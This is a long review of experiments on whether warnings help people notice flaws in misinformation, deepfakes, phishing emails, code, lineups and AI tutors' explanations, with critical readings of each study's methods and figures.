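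Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them!*, describe two explanations from memory research for why people still rely on a false statement after it has been corrected. People may never fully work the correction into their understanding of the event, or they may later recall the false statement without the correction. Readers build a story in which the materials caused the fire, and a correction that removes this cause without supplying another leaves the fire unexplained.

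In 2010, psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested whether a warning at the outset could prevent this. They gave 125 students a series of messages about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home, and most of the students got a later message saying the passengers were not elderly. The researchers then asked questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus, and counted the answers that relied on the passengers' age.

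| What the students read | Average number of references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then correction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.12 |
| Correction that said who the passengers really were | 2.22 |

The general warning said that the media do not always check facts before releasing them. It made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help students who remembered the correction. The specific warning described the continued influence effect, with two examples. It was not a specific cue as defined earlier, because it described a weakness in people's reasoning without indicating where the error was. The warning worked about as well as telling people that the passengers were really college hockey players, which fills the gap the correction left in the story.

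In a second experiment, the researchers combined the specific warning with the detail about the hockey players. References to elderly passengers fell to about one per person, but 17 of the 42 students still made at least one. Some of these students said they hadn't believed the correction or weren't sure. They relied on the false statement no more than the students who believed the correction, so disbelief does not explain the statement's remaining influence.

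In these experiments people had believed the false statement for a while. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, instead told people that a video was fake before they watched it. In the first of their three experiments, 75 people saw a deepfake of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A notice beforehand said that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Another 100 people saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

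Afterwards, 52 of the 75 agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason. Only 12 of the 100 people who had not heard the confession judged him guilty on the basis of what they saw. In the third experiment, which used a different technology, a vegan influencer admitted to a milder offense, eating a burger. Again, 15 of the 30 people who had read the warning and agreed that the video was fake relied on it to conclude that the influencer had eaten the burger.

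The second experiment added a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", and a real video of an actor making the same confession. The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty because of the video.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 37 (86%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| General | 25 of 40 (63%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 16 of 34 (47%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |

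With the general warning, people were no more likely to say that the deepfake was fake, but they were less sure of Carter's guilt, whichever video they had seen. This drop in certainty about his guilt looks larger for the deepfake, but the groups were small and the analysis did not show that the effect of the warnings depended on which video people saw. The warning thus reduced the video's influence without improving detection, whereas in the first experiment people detected the fake and it still influenced them.

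A more charitable interpretation is that these viewers may have answered the question about guilt as they would for a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though the film is fiction. Carter does not exist, and the video was nearly all they knew about him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although people's written explanations showed no sign of such confusion. I would expect the effect to be smaller for a real politician about whom people have other information, but the participants in these experiments had no such information about Carter.

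Giving people another reason to distrust a false statement doesn't reliably help. Ecker and colleagues found that pointing out a source's conflict of interest reduced reliance on a false claim, though less than a direct correction did, and that doing both worked best. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found no added benefit when researchers attacked the credibility of a witness in a video they had already labeled as fake.

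In a study of AI explanations, then, a participant who flags a flaw may still be influenced by it. A student could mark the tutor's sentence about the 3% chance as wrong and, a few questions later, still reason as if a p-value were the probability that the drug does nothing. Researchers who recorded only the flag would count this as a success.

### When a warning taints the truth

Warned eyewitnesses sometimes reject details that the second account got right. Smołka and Rubínová explain that this is called the tainted truth effect because a true detail becomes suspect when it appears in a source that people have learned to distrust. In the three experiments that introduced the term, warned people recognized fewer of the details that the account had described truthfully. The effect appeared for peripheral details but not for central ones, and it was strongest when the warning cast doubt on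 the person who gave the account. In *Warning against warnings*, Szpitalak and Polczyk studied people who were warned about an account that contained no errors. A warning can't help these people, and it may make their memory reports worse.

This seems to conflict with Blank and Launay's analysis, which found only a small, uncertain harm to memory for true details. Much of the difference may come from which true details the researchers tested. Many of those in Blank and Launay's analysis had been mentioned only vaguely in the account or left out, so suspicion of the account was less likely to affect them. The tainted truth experiments tested details that the account had repeated correctly. Those experiments are the better guide to AI explanations, because the sound sentences that a warning might lead people to doubt come from the same tutor as the flawed ones.

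In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared a general warning about misleading articles on social media with tags on individual headlines that read "Disputed" or "Rated false". Both approaches made people believe false headlines somewhat less, and "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed". The tags did not affect belief in untagged headlines, whether true or false, but the general warning also lowered belief in true headlines.

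A tag does little to reduce belief in accurate information because someone else has already identified what is false. A general warning leaves readers to do this themselves, and those who can't can only lower their trust in everything. Deepfake research has produced the same result. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, nearly half of the warned viewers identified more than one video as fake when only one was. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings about deepfakes for this reason.

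The harm a general message does probably depends on who receives it. People who already distrust most news gain little from another reason to doubt it. *Striking the balance between fake and real* found that the effects of media literacy messages varied with how much people already trusted the media, and suggests tailoring the message accordingly.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Some researchers have tried to teach people how misinformation works as well as warn them about it. In the online game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads false news and learn common tricks, such as impersonating an expert or stirring up emotion. The designers call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that exposes the body to a weakened virus. In early evaluations, people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing.

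Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued in 2023 that these evaluations had not separated better discrimination from greater suspicion. They reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every level of readiness to call something false. If people only become more suspicious, their hits and false alarms rise together along the same curve, whereas getting better at telling true from false moves them to a higher curve.

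Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games did not make players better at telling true headlines from false ones when the two sets were comparable. Players became more likely to call any headline false.

The choice of true headlines strongly affects the test results. If the true headlines are so familiar or bland that nobody would doubt them, a more suspicious player will still accept them while rejecting more of the false ones, which looks like better judgment. When the true headlines are as surprising as the false ones, the player's suspicion shows up as false alarms, meaning true headlines judged to be false.

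Supporters of inoculation have replied with new data. Leder and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding exercises with feedback to the game improved players' ability to tell true from false. In 2025, Simchon and colleagues combined experiments on inoculation games and videos, using the kind of analysis the critics had called for, and found that participants became better at telling true from false without becoming more suspicious in general.

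The dispute is not settled, but both sides now agree that lower belief in false headlines is not enough to show that a game works. The result with feedback is also plausible because players who find out which of their answers were wrong can learn that they have been too suspicious as well as too trusting, and a warning doesn't give them that practice.

### From eyewitnesses to learners

The eyewitness research applies most directly to people who already know something about the subject. A student who learned the correct definition of a p-value last term is much like a witness who saw the original event. Even a warning that comes after an AI tutor's flawed explanation could help, since the student can set that explanation aside and go back to the definition they learned.

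A beginner has no earlier version to go back to. The closest equivalent in the eyewitness experiments is the students who knew that some descriptions were wrong but had noticed no problem with the one about the bungalow. They usually chose the bungalow. A beginner may be even worse off, because those students had at least seen the house.

Eyewitness tests also differ from learning from a tutor because participants only have to remember the film, so they can do well while ignoring the account entirely. If a warning makes them pay less attention to the account, as the brain scans suggest, their scores don't suffer. A learner who pays less attention to the tutor may avoid being misled by the false sentence about the p-value, but may also miss the twenty correct ones around it and have no other teacher to learn from.

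Witnesses also know which source to prefer, because the researchers ask about the film and often tell them to answer from it. A learner who is told only that "the tutor may be wrong" isn't given another source to rely on. Supplying one, such as a textbook page next to the tutor's answer, would probably help, though the learner would then have to read both and notice that they conflict.

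## What changes when the same material is shown with and without a request to look?

Asking people to look for a flaw can multiply the number who find it, or make almost no difference. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which everyone gets the same or nearly the same material and only the instruction changes. None of these experiments used AI explanations. Participants dealt with phishing emails, reviewed computer code, watched fake videos or explained their own choices from a photo lineup. But the researchers recorded what people noticed, whereas most of the misinformation experiments recorded only what people later remembered.

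### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a genuine message, such as a bank notice, to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *The design of phishing studies*, Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to role-play handling 50 emails, some genuine and some phishing. They told only half the participants that the study was about recognizing phishing.

The informed participants were better at telling the two kinds of email apart, so the instruction did more than make them more suspicious. They also took longer to decide, which suggests that they examined the emails more closely, much as forewarned readers read the police cadet's account of a burglary more slowly.

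Parsons and colleagues conclude that studies which ask people to identify phishing may not represent real users, who are rarely reminded of the risk. Their own uninformed group only approximated real users. These participants were playing a role with nobody's money or accounts at stake, which could have made them more careless than they would be at work, but they could also have been more careful because a researcher had set the task. Performance also varied greatly with the type of sender, so a different set of emails might have produced a larger or smaller gain from being informed.

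*Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* (Pattinson, Jerram and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper from the same team, also reports that informed participants managed phishing emails better. Its stated limitations include that the participants were university students and that the study did not measure how often people really fall for phishing.

In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (2016), Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis used two online experiments to compare how people recognize phishing emails with how they decide what to do with them. According to their *Better Beware* (2019), the 152 participants in the first experiment checked 40 emails for a fictional office worker. For each email, they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and chose what they would do with it, such as click the link, archive it, delete it or report it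 as spam. In the second experiment, the researchers varied which of the two tasks people did.

People performed differently when they judged emails than when they decided how to respond. Telling them how common phishing was in the set did not change their performance, and neither did the order of the questions. Deleting an email requires less certainty than calling it fake, so a cautious person might delete a message they think is probably genuine.

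However, the participants in the first experiment had all seen a cartoon that taught them how to spot phishing. The experiment therefore compared judging with acting among people who were already on their guard, and even they had limited ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. They were also sometimes too cautious. As an attention check, the researchers included an email that told readers to answer that it was not phishing. Many participants found this suspicious and marked it as phishing, so the researchers dropped the check.

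Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, repeated the task with 98 people who had let researchers monitor their home computers. These people detected phishing about as well as the earlier participants, but their scores were unrelated to whether malicious software, files or web addresses turned up on their computers. Canfield and colleagues later analyzed the same people's confidence and found fewer cases of malicious files among those whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Neither result is strong, because the sample was small and malicious files can arrive without a phishing email. But the first result does not support using detection-task scores to predict what happens to people at home.

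### Security flaws in computer code

In code review, programmers check a colleague's changes before those changes become part of a product. They are already looking for problems, so their detection is never fully spontaneous, but an instruction can still change which problems they look for.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, with two security flaws planted in it. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can defeat quickly.

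The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three also had a checklist of security questions to work through.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
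| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, counting both flaws together, developers found 12% without the security instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the developers who received the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

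Neither checklist added a significant benefit, although both contained questions that pointed to the planted flaws. A few developers said they had ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review.

The researchers then revealed the flaws and asked people why they had missed them. Developers without the security instruction most often said they had missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something else, such as how readable the code was. The only one of them who found it worked at a bank that regularly warned staff about logging sensitive data. For MD5, developers both with and without the instruction most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. One developer with a checklist wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

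The study's biggest gap is that Braz and colleagues report whether developers found the two planted flaws but not how often they objected to sound code. The instruction may therefore have made developers more suspicious in general as well as better at telling flawed code from sound code. It also told them what kind of flaw to look for, because the word "security" ruled out most of the things a reviewer might check. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the study finished it, and those who did may have been unusually interested or skilled.

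An earlier study from the same group used a vaguer prompt. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 developers review code for managing employees' vacations. In one version, an attacker could enter a database command in a field meant for an employee's ID, a textbook attack called SQL injection. In the other, the code failed to check a number, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

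On the first review, 52 of 80 developers found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 found the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did.

No group reviewed the code again without a warning, so rereading may account for some of the new finds. The code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 developers had missed the first time, and none of them reported it on the second review, which suggests that rereading alone did little. But by then they were looking for security flaws and may have passed over other kinds of bugs.

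The warning also helped a few people who said they had noticed the SQL injection on the first review but had not been confident that it was an issue. They reported it after the warning, and researchers could easily mistake those reports for new discoveries.

### A fake video among real ones

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes an experiment in which people in the UK watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise and then five more clips of him. For some viewers, the fourth clip was a deepfake. The table shows how the three groups differed.

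| | Five real clips, no warning | One fake clip, no warning | One fake clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 361 | 354 | 365 |
| Question afterwards | Was anything out of the ordinary? | Was anything out of the ordinary? | Which clips are fake? |
| Answers counted | Any "yes" | Any "yes" | The fake clip and no other |
| Result | 34.1% | 32.9% | 21.6% |

The first two groups answered the same question, so their results are comparable. Viewers who had seen the fake were no more likely to report something odd than viewers who had seen only real clips. Without that control group, the 32.9% might have looked like a modest success at detection. Truth-default theory would predict this failure, since a harmless celebrity clip gives people little reason to think about deception.

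The 32.9% for unwarned viewers and the 21.6% for warned viewers measure different things, so the 11-point gap doesn't show that the warning made detection worse. The 32.9% includes everyone who found anything odd, and the clip these viewers chose most often was real. The 21.6% leaves out anyone who picked the fake along with another clip. Since 45% of the warned viewers picked more than one clip, and some of them presumably included the fake, the hit rate for warned viewers could be anywhere from 22% to 67%.

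The strict scoring also makes the warned viewers look less capable than they were. Someone who judged each clip with 65% accuracy, about the same as leading detection software at the time, would get all five right in only 12% of attempts. Among the warned viewers who picked a single clip, 39% chose the fake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

The experiment therefore shows that the fake did not stand out to unwarned viewers, and that many warned viewers still made mistakes. It cannot show how much the warning helped, because the researchers did not ask both groups which clips were fake and score the answers the same way.

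Among unwarned viewers, younger people and people who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, but the presence of the fake made no significant difference to how often they did so. They seem to have been more suspicious of videos in general rather than better at detecting fakes. Among warned viewers, by contrast, older people were slightly better at picking out the fake.

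These results all come from one high-quality deepfake made by a visual-effects artist. A clumsier fake might have drawn comments from unwarned viewers, or given warned viewers more flaws to find.

### A swapped choice from a lineup

People sometimes accept a choice they did not make and even give reasons for it, which psychologists call choice blindness. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested whether warnings reduce it. They showed 119 people, mostly psychology students, four films of minor crimes. After each film, participants picked the culprit from six photographs or said the culprit was not among them.

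Two days later, the participants had to explain their decisions as if to a judge. For two of the four films, the researchers showed them a face they had not chosen. One group first read the warning "Keep in mind that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures!" A second group read the same warning after explaining all four decisions. A third group read a longer warning after their explanations, about how a witness's choice could get mixed up with another person. The fourth group read no warning.

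The researchers recorded whether people objected when they saw the wrong face. They later asked everyone whether anything had seemed strange. Finally, they told everyone that some participants had seen swapped faces, and asked each person whether they had and which faces were wrong. The published odds correspond to roughly the following shares of swapped faces.

| Warning | Noticed on seeing the face | Noticed by the end |
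|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 65% |
| Before the faces | 31% | 61% |
| After the faces | 14% | 68% |
| After the faces, with an explanation | 14% | 50% |

A warning beforehand seems to have made detection happen earlier without increasing the total number of detections. Sagana and colleagues think earlier detection could still matter in a criminal case, because an early objection can stop a mistake from affecting other evidence. Timing also matters to a student, who may not realize that a tutor's explanation was wrong until after handing in the homework.

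The evidence for even this benefit is uncertain. At first, the forewarned group did significantly better than the two groups warned later, but not significantly better than the group with no warning. These results are hard to interpret because the groups warned later had not yet read their warnings when they saw the faces. All three comparison groups were therefore in the same position, and the differences among them were probably due to chance. The forewarned group had a higher rate than each of them, but comparing it with all three combined would have been a clearer test.

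The lack of a difference at the end is also weak evidence that warnings don't increase detection. By then, everyone had read that some faces were swapped, which was a stronger and more specific hint than any warning. Participants reported more than a third of the swaps only at this stage. Sagana and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have brought every group close to its maximum detection rate, hiding any advantage from an earlier warning.

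Some people may also have sensed a problem without mentioning it. Confidence in the swapped identifications fell from 69% to 44% after participants saw the wrong face, but only from 71% to 66% for identifications that the researchers did not swap. Similarly, some readers in the physics experiment showed a skin response to impossible statements but did not report them.

### When does a request to look help?

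These results may be uneven because a request to look mainly helps people who are able to recognize the flaw and can see some sign of it. The request provides neither the ability nor the sign, so it should help little when either is missing.

Code review supports this explanation best and shows that the two requirements are separate. The name "MD5" was in plain view, but some developers did not know it signaled a problem, and asking them to think about security could not give them that knowledge. By contrast, realizing that an unchecked number could be negative and cause trouble takes little specialist knowledge, and more of the developers who missed this flaw blamed inattention than ignorance. But the code contained no familiar warning sign like the one for SQL injection, and the prompt helped only a few developers.

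How rarely people notice a flaw unprompted is a poor guide to whether they could find it if asked. Only one of 33 developers spotted the password in the log without a security instruction, but nearly half did when given one. The instruction increased detection of MD5 by about as much, although far more people had found that flaw on their own.

The phishing results fit less closely. Anyone who checks can see a false link or an odd sender address, and Parsons and colleagues' informed participants were better at telling phishing from genuine emails. But Canfield's participants still struggled despite having training and a direct question. Perhaps the most convincing emails contained too few clues.

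The deepfake study shows that the task was hard, but it did not isolate the effect of the warning, which may have helped a great deal or not at all. The deepfake is therefore not a clear example of a flaw beyond people's ability to detect.

In choice-blindness tests, the odds of noticing a swap were 2.4 times as high for people whose original decision had been accurate, probably because they had a better memory to compare with the new face. The odds were also 1.9 times as high for people who had said the culprit was absent and were then shown a face anyway, which is a more obvious mismatch than one face in place of another. But Sagana and colleagues point out that people also miss swaps in tasks that require little memory, so weak memory cannot fully explain why they miss them.

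This explanation also risks being circular. If a flaw counts as beyond people's ability whenever a warning fails to help them find it, no result could contradict the explanation. Researchers need a separate measure of ability, and the measures in the code studies are weak. Developers gave their reasons for missing a flaw after seeing the answer. In the 2022 study, developers' reported familiarity with vulnerabilities did not significantly predict who found either flaw.

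A request may also change what people think their job is. Three of the developers who missed MD5 without a security instruction said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. Braz and colleagues describe a related experiment in which computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of the 20 who had to produce a secure solution achieved at least some level of security. As far as anyone knows, the second group had no more training than the first, but the instructions gave them a reason to use what they knew. Likewise, a student who knows what a p-value is may assume that checking the statistics tutor is the school's job unless someone asks the student to do it.

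## How often do people notice flaws in AI explanations during a task of their own?

People using an AI explanation for a task of their own seem to miss most of its flaws, but few studies have counted what they notice. In one that did, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a statistics chatbot's errors. Most other experiments record whether people followed a wrong answer, but not whether they noticed anything wrong with it. Some also warned participants about errors beforehand, so their results apply to forewarned readers, even though participants weren't asked to look for flaws.

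### Learners with a faulty statistics chatbot

The 15% figure comes from a study by Li and colleagues, in which 177 learners used a statistics chatbot and some of them encountered planted errors. It probably overestimates spontaneous detection, because the report button and the bonus encouraged learners to report problems. The figure does exclude anyone who had doubts but didn't press the button, although the bonus gave people a reason to press it.

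The learners' answers to the practice problems suggest that few of them worked around the errors without reporting them. Stevens News reports that learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the affected problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. If many had noticed and corrected for the errors, their accuracy should have been closer to the other group's, though some may have sensed a problem and been unable to work out the right answer. Li and colleagues call the setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Other differences between the groups may therefore account for part of the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, since it is at least 30 points.

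Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to learn the material, possibly because learners who trusted the chatbot blamed themselves when they struggled with the problems.

Some learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Others accepted answers because they felt the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li thinks the chatbot's eloquence and confidence made it seem competent. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often, though finding errors may have been what lowered their trust. They may also have reported more of the sound responses as flawed.

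People with little experience of chatbots and people who were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but accuracy dropped most among people with less prior knowledge of statistics and among women. Prior knowledge may protect learners even from errors they don't notice. Someone who already knows what a p-value is can answer the practice problem correctly without reading the chatbot's definition closely enough to see that it is wrong, while a beginner has only that definition to work from. Li suggests introducing such chatbots late in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. In a later experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried making the chatbot's answers shorter or more tentative.

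An experiment on mathematics tutoring had more encouraging results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve problems on an online tutoring platform. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got no feedback. The researchers' summary mentions no warning about errors, so the study probably comes close to measuring spontaneous detection. But learners also rated the feedback's accuracy, and asking them to do so can raise doubts if the question comes early.

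Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback. Surprisingly, learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none. They also spent more time on the task and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

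This may be right, but the evidence for it is indirect. The tests before and after each lesson used the same questions, so learners could have improved partly by thinking about questions they had already seen, which the extra time would have helped them do. The group with errors in half of its feedback did not show a significant gain. With about 60 people in each group, the difference between groups could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that occasional errors do more harm than constant ones because they are harder to spot.

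The subject probably matters too, because a learner who doubts a step in a calculation can redo it, but one who doubts a definition of a p-value can only compare it with another definition. Mathematics feedback that is wrong every time may be among the easiest AI errors to notice. The statistics chatbot's errors were closer to those that users of an AI tutor would encounter.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

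Even a beginner can in principle notice when an explanation contradicts itself, because both conflicting statements are on the screen. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined how people respond to such explanations, first in a small study with ChatGPT and then in a larger experiment.

In the small study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. The researchers told them that each question had a correct answer and none were trick questions, then asked them to find the answers and say how confident they were. The script contained no warning about errors, so this was close to the baseline, although asking people how confident they are encourages them to evaluate their answers.

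ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant gave the same wrong answer. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a correct response (5.97). The number of cases is very small, but participants showed no sign of unease about these wrong answers.

Some participants noticed contradictions. In one response, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and also that both had hosted twice. In another conversation, it gave 2008 as the year of Tesla's first car and later changed this to 2006. The participant who noticed the change asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Other errors were less noticeable. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT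 assumed the wrong board size, and a participant accepted the answer until a source revealed the mistake.

The researchers then had people do the same tasks again with a list of suggested follow-up messages, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Only three of the 47 repeated answers changed, all from wrong to right, but in two of those cases ChatGPT itself gave the right answer the second time.

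In the larger experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with a response from an invented AI system called Theta. The experiment did not test spontaneous detection, because the introduction told everyone that Theta's responses "may be inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent, even when they sound convincing". This warning was general but fairly strong, since it mentioned inconsistency. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong, and they got no feedback during the task.

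ChatGPT wrote the explanations for Theta's wrong answers, and three of the twelve contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice these contradictions, because the responses were under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge.

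| What came with Theta's wrong answer | How often people gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% |
| An explanation with no contradiction | 83% |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | 70% |

People were about as likely to accept the wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself as when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation usually provides, without doing much more. Seven times out of ten, people who had read a warning about inconsistency still gave an answer that the explanation refuted.

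Some of the 30% who answered correctly may have known the answer or guessed, without noticing the contradiction. In comments at the end, 19 people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory. At most 155 people had seen a contradictory explanation. The number who noticed is probably higher than 19, because nobody asked participants about contradictions specifically.

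The comparison between the last two rows also doesn't isolate the effect of the contradictions. They arose naturally in the answers to three particular questions, and people may have found those answers less plausible for other reasons. The researchers had also picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong without help, so many participants were inclined to give the wrong answer before Theta gave it. This makes the agreement rates higher than they would be for easier questions.

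### Explanations that don't support their conclusion

An explanation can also fail without contradicting itself, if its reason doesn't support the answer. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true 20 statements were, saw an AI system's verdict on each one and could then revise their rating. The statements were news headlines for some people and trivia for others. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation for it.

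The researchers waited until after the experiment to reveal that some of the AI's feedback was deceptive, so participants had no warning about the AI, but their whole task was to decide what was true. This unusual combination is hard to place on the scale. Participants had more reason to think about accuracy than the student with homework does, but they were judging the headline and weren't told to judge the explanation.

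When an AI said without explanation that a false headline was true, people's belief in it rose by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Adding an explanation raised belief by another 0.3 points. When the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true without the verdict being true, belief in the false headline was about 0.35 points lower than when it was valid. The 0.3 and 0.35 figures come from separate analyses, so they can only be compared roughly, but the pattern resembles the one for Theta. Bad reasoning removed much of the belief that an explanation adds to a wrong answer, but people still believed the false headline more than they would have without the AI.

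Danry and colleagues interpret this as evidence that logical skills could protect people, and recommend teaching those skills. The experiment only partly supports this interpretation. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had found the reasoning faulty, and an irrelevant explanation might be less convincing even to someone who never thinks about its logic. Participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the ability to resist a tempting first answer, were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations. For true headlines that the AI called false, invalid reasoning made no significant difference.

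Self-rated knowledge did not help either. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so this may reflect overconfidence, as Danry and colleagues suggest.

It can be hard to plant errors reliably, as one of the study's published trivia examples shows. The researchers classed the statement that the black box in a plane is black as true, and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders really are bright orange, so a participant who accepted the "deceptive" explanation was right but would have counted as deceived. This item doesn't affect the results above, which are for news headlines.

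### Wrong reasons for the right answer

If the AI's answer is correct and only its explanation is wrong, missing the flaw may do no harm at first, because the person follows the advice and gets the right result. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked whether missing the flaw hurts people's performance later, when they have to do the task alone.

The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They first read a description of each style and classified six buildings without help. They then classified twelve more, with or without support from an AI whose answers were always right, and another six alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to be careful.

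One group saw explanations that did not fit the AI's answer. For example, the AI might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but justify this with features of Art Deco. The published procedure includes no warning that explanations might be wrong, so the study serves as a baseline for detection without forewarning. Participants could have caught the mismatch, because a button let them reopen the style descriptions at any time during the twelve classifications they made with the AI's support.

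| Support during the main task | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations have a misinformation effect, like the one in eyewitness research. Their main evidence is the nine-point difference between people who had seen correct explanations and people who had seen wrong ones, measured once everyone was working alone. The difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085 after correction for multiple comparisons).

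Most of the difference also seems to have been there from the start. Between the first test and the last, the group with correct explanations improved by only 2.5 points more than the group with wrong ones, so it must have begun nearly seven points ahead. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well on their own as people who had seen the AI's answers with no explanation, so there is little sign that the wrong explanations damaged their ability to classify buildings.

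The descriptions of the styles are better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower, by about eight points, than people who had seen only the AI's answers. This makes sense if people learned to recognize the buildings mainly from the pictures and correct labels, but picked up mistaken ideas about what defines each style from the explanations. However, they did not score significantly lower than the group with correct explanations or the group with no AI, and another AI model graded the descriptions.

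None of these measures shows how many people noticed that an explanation was wrong. Someone who missed the mismatch and someone who saw it but trusted the label would give the same answer. The best hint is that people given wrong explanations rejected the AI's correct answer 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people given correct explanations. Some of them may have spotted the flaw, concluded reasonably but mistakenly that the classification was wrong too, and lost the bonus as a result.

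The same can happen to a statistics student. Suppose an AI tutor correctly concludes that a result with a p-value of 0.03 is significant at the 5% level, but wrongly adds that there is a 3% chance the drug has no effect. The student gets the homework question right, so neither the student nor the teacher has reason to recheck the explanation until the student has to explain what a p-value means on an exam.

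### Not reading the explanation, and reading it without noticing

A reader can miss a flaw either by not reading the sentence that contains it or by reading the sentence and accepting it. A warning or a better explanation would have to work differently in each case. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that the first failure can be common.

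The researchers had set out to study trust. Participants looked at data on university students, such as their grades and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, usually with an explanation of which data had influenced it most, and made a final decision. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The researchers gave a general introduction to the task and did not tell participants after each case whether they had been right. They mention no warning about errors, so this study too was close to the baseline.

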